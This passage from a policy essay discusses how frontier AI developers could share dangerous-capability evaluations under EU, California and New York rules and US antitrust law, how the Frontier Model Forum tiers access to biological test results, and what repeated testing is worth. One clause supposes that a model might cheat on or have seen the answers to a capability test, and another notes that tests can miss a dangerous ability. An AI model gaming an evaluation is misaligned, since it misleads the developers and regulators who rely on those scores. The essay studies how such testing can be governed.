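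In theory, the reference model could belong to a rival, but the developer would need "sufficient visibility" into it. The European Commission assumes a developer has this only if it made the model itself or has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Firms that keep their models closed are unlikely to share that information with a competitor. The exemption is also of little use for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, where testing matters most.

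The code could also complicate plans for a shared testing body, because it requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would probably get most of its money from the industry, so it might need safeguards to count as independent.

Firms can follow the same code and still draw different conclusions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of those choices. A firm could then learn what the Forum's categories leave out, such as why a rival considered a result good enough.

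California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more of the testing method to the developer. According to METR, which quotes the law, a large developer's framework must describe how the firm incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A firm could write a shared benchmark into its framework, and would then have to use it, because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Developers must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The law does not provide for a developer to use a rival's result instead of assessing its own model.

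New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires each large developer to publish how it manages severe risks and to report serious incidents. Under all three laws, firms can share tools and use outside testers, but each firm remains responsible for its own model.

### What competition law allows

Firms that test together must also avoid breaking competition law. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) called the conflict between that law and cooperation on AI "underexplored" two years before the Forum's launch. By late 2026, the conflict had become a public dispute.

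Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The rule of reason would probably apply to developing a benchmark together or agreeing on a technical standard. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because courts could see it as a restriction on output.

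The legal risk of a shared test depends on what firms agree to do with it. Six firms could build a test together and each decide how to act on its own results. But if they promised one another not to release any model until it passed, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output.

Firms might not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by arguing only that it made people safer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about coordinated slowdowns and presented their views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert thought that a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably prevents agencies from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against harm to competition. Firms would have a stronger defense if they could show that sharing produced better tests at a lower cost.

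Sharing information can also cause trouble because rivals could use it to coordinate their business decisions. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that information is safer to share if it is routine rather than strategic, historical rather than current, and combined rather than specific to one company. The average score of a past comparison group would be safer on all three counts. A score for an unreleased model would be riskier, since it could reveal how strong a rival's next product is and when it might appear.

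The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The law excludes agreements to restrict output.

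Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that this law often won't help, because formal contracts don't suit such fast-moving work and official opinions on specific proposals can take months. These problems are serious for a firm that has just found a vulnerability affecting its rivals, but they matter less for building a benchmark or planning a controlled trial, which takes months anyway. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that firms have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

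Legal uncertainty seems to have limited cooperation between firms without stopping it. Meserole told Congress that members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. They had not discussed how to counter it. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

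The antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024, the month of the Forum's first classifications, by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, they asked for comments on new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for clear legal protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

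Much of the later debate concerned a bigger request, Amodei's call in September 2026 for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). A private lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating a slowdown (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

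The criticism and the lawsuit could make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between rivals, though neither is mainly about shared tests. New guidance from the agencies would be of limited help because it would not protect firms from private suits or claims under state law. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed a formal exemption, though many welcomed guidance. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. In Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official says that enforcers need to hear more about proposed collaborations before judging them.

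A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 would go further than guidance by protecting companies that share information or help one another to address listed dangers, including biological and cyber weapons. The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. Just Security's contributors support the bill and advised its sponsors on it. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists the Senate version as referred to the Judiciary Committee.

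### Who may see the results

Firms have another reason to withhold the results of biological tests, because a detailed report could help an attacker. In its March 2025 brief on reporting, the Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, broad method, type of participants, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
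| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those directly responsible for managing the risk, such as the model's developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

The tier can depend on the result. For example, a firm would normally name the model it tested, but not if naming it would point attackers to a serious weakness. It could share details of a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

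The second tier includes other developers, so the scheme lets member firms exchange much of what they would need to judge one another's tests, though the public would see less. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but the experts did not agree enough for those techniques to be placed in the first tier. A firm can instead publish rough details, such as how many hours its staff spent on elicitation.

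Private test sets are harder to share. The Frontier Model Forum generally restricts them to the developers, evaluators and security officials who need them for a decision, but a footnote suggests that evaluators might share them through trusted networks, including the Forum. One firm could then write a test for all six to use without publishing it.

Keeping a test secret also keeps its questions out of training data. A test shared by six firms could leak from any of them, and a leak would spoil it for all six. Firms could reduce this risk by having a trusted outsider hold the questions and run them on each model.

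Some experts want developers to share more details of their tests when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. These details are less likely to help an attacker, and outsiders need them to check the claim. A rival firm would also need them before relying on the result to skip its own test.

### The value and cost of repetition

Repeated tests can catch mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems their own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Felstead suggests the companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared attention from regulators.

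Different teams may also get different levels of performance from the same model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation practices of eight developers. These practices include flexible limits on how much text a model can process or generate in cyber tests, and counting the best of five attempts in some chemical or biological tests. If three teams tested one model and got scores of 40%, 55% and 70%, the 70% score would be the best guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve, provided that the model had not cheated or seen the answers. A firm that relied only on the 40% score would underestimate the danger.

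These arguments support having several teams test the same model, but the Forum's members mostly run similar tests on their own models. When OpenAI runs a virology test on GPT-6.2 Astra, it does not check Anthropic's finding about Claude. OpenAI may discover a faulty question or a poor grader, which is useful, but firms would also discover such faults if they all used one shared test.

Repetition is also less reliable when the teams use similar tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. Now suppose each team's overall chance of missing it is still 20%, but there is a 10% chance that both tests miss it because of a shared flaw, such as omitting the relevant step of an attack. Both teams will then miss it about 11% of the time, and adding more teams with the same kind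 of test could never bring that figure below 10%. The gaps described earlier, such as the concentration on English and the lack of separate scores for the release of a pathogen, could easily produce such a flaw.

Repetition also uses money and expert time that could go into other tests. At the invented prices above, six firms that each build and run a similar benchmark spend $6.6 million in total. For $6.4 million, they could build four different benchmarks and run all four on every firm's model. They would lose some protection against errors in any one benchmark but cover three more subjects. They could recover some of that protection by paying a second team to retest models that score close to a threshold, where an error is most likely to change a decision.
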